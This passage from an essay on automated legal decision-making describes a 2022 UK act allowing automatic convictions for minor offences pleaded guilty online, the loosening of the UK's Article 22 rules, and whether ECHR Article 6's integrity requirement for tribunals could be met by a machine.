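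The British Parliament has fewer limits. In 2022 it passed an act that lets defendants who plead guilty online to certain minor offences accept an automatic conviction and a fixed penalty, without a magistrate considering the case. The conviction has legal force, though a magistrates' court can set it aside if it is unjust. The program that handles these cases has almost nothing to decide, since the defendant has admitted the offence and the penalty is fixed. In 2025 Parliament also relaxed the British version of Article 22, which now restricts automated decisions mainly when they use sensitive data, such as health records. People can still ask for human intervention.

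A European country that wanted a machine to decide disputed cases would also have to satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 guarantees a hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It doesn't explicitly require the tribunal to be human, and a parliament could establish a machine by law. But in a 2020 case about the appointment of judges in Iceland, the European Court of Human Rights said that a tribunal's members must have technical competence and moral integrity. A government could measure a machine's competence, but to meet the integrity requirement it would have to persuade the court that consistent and unbiased rulings are enough, or that the requirement applies only to human judges.
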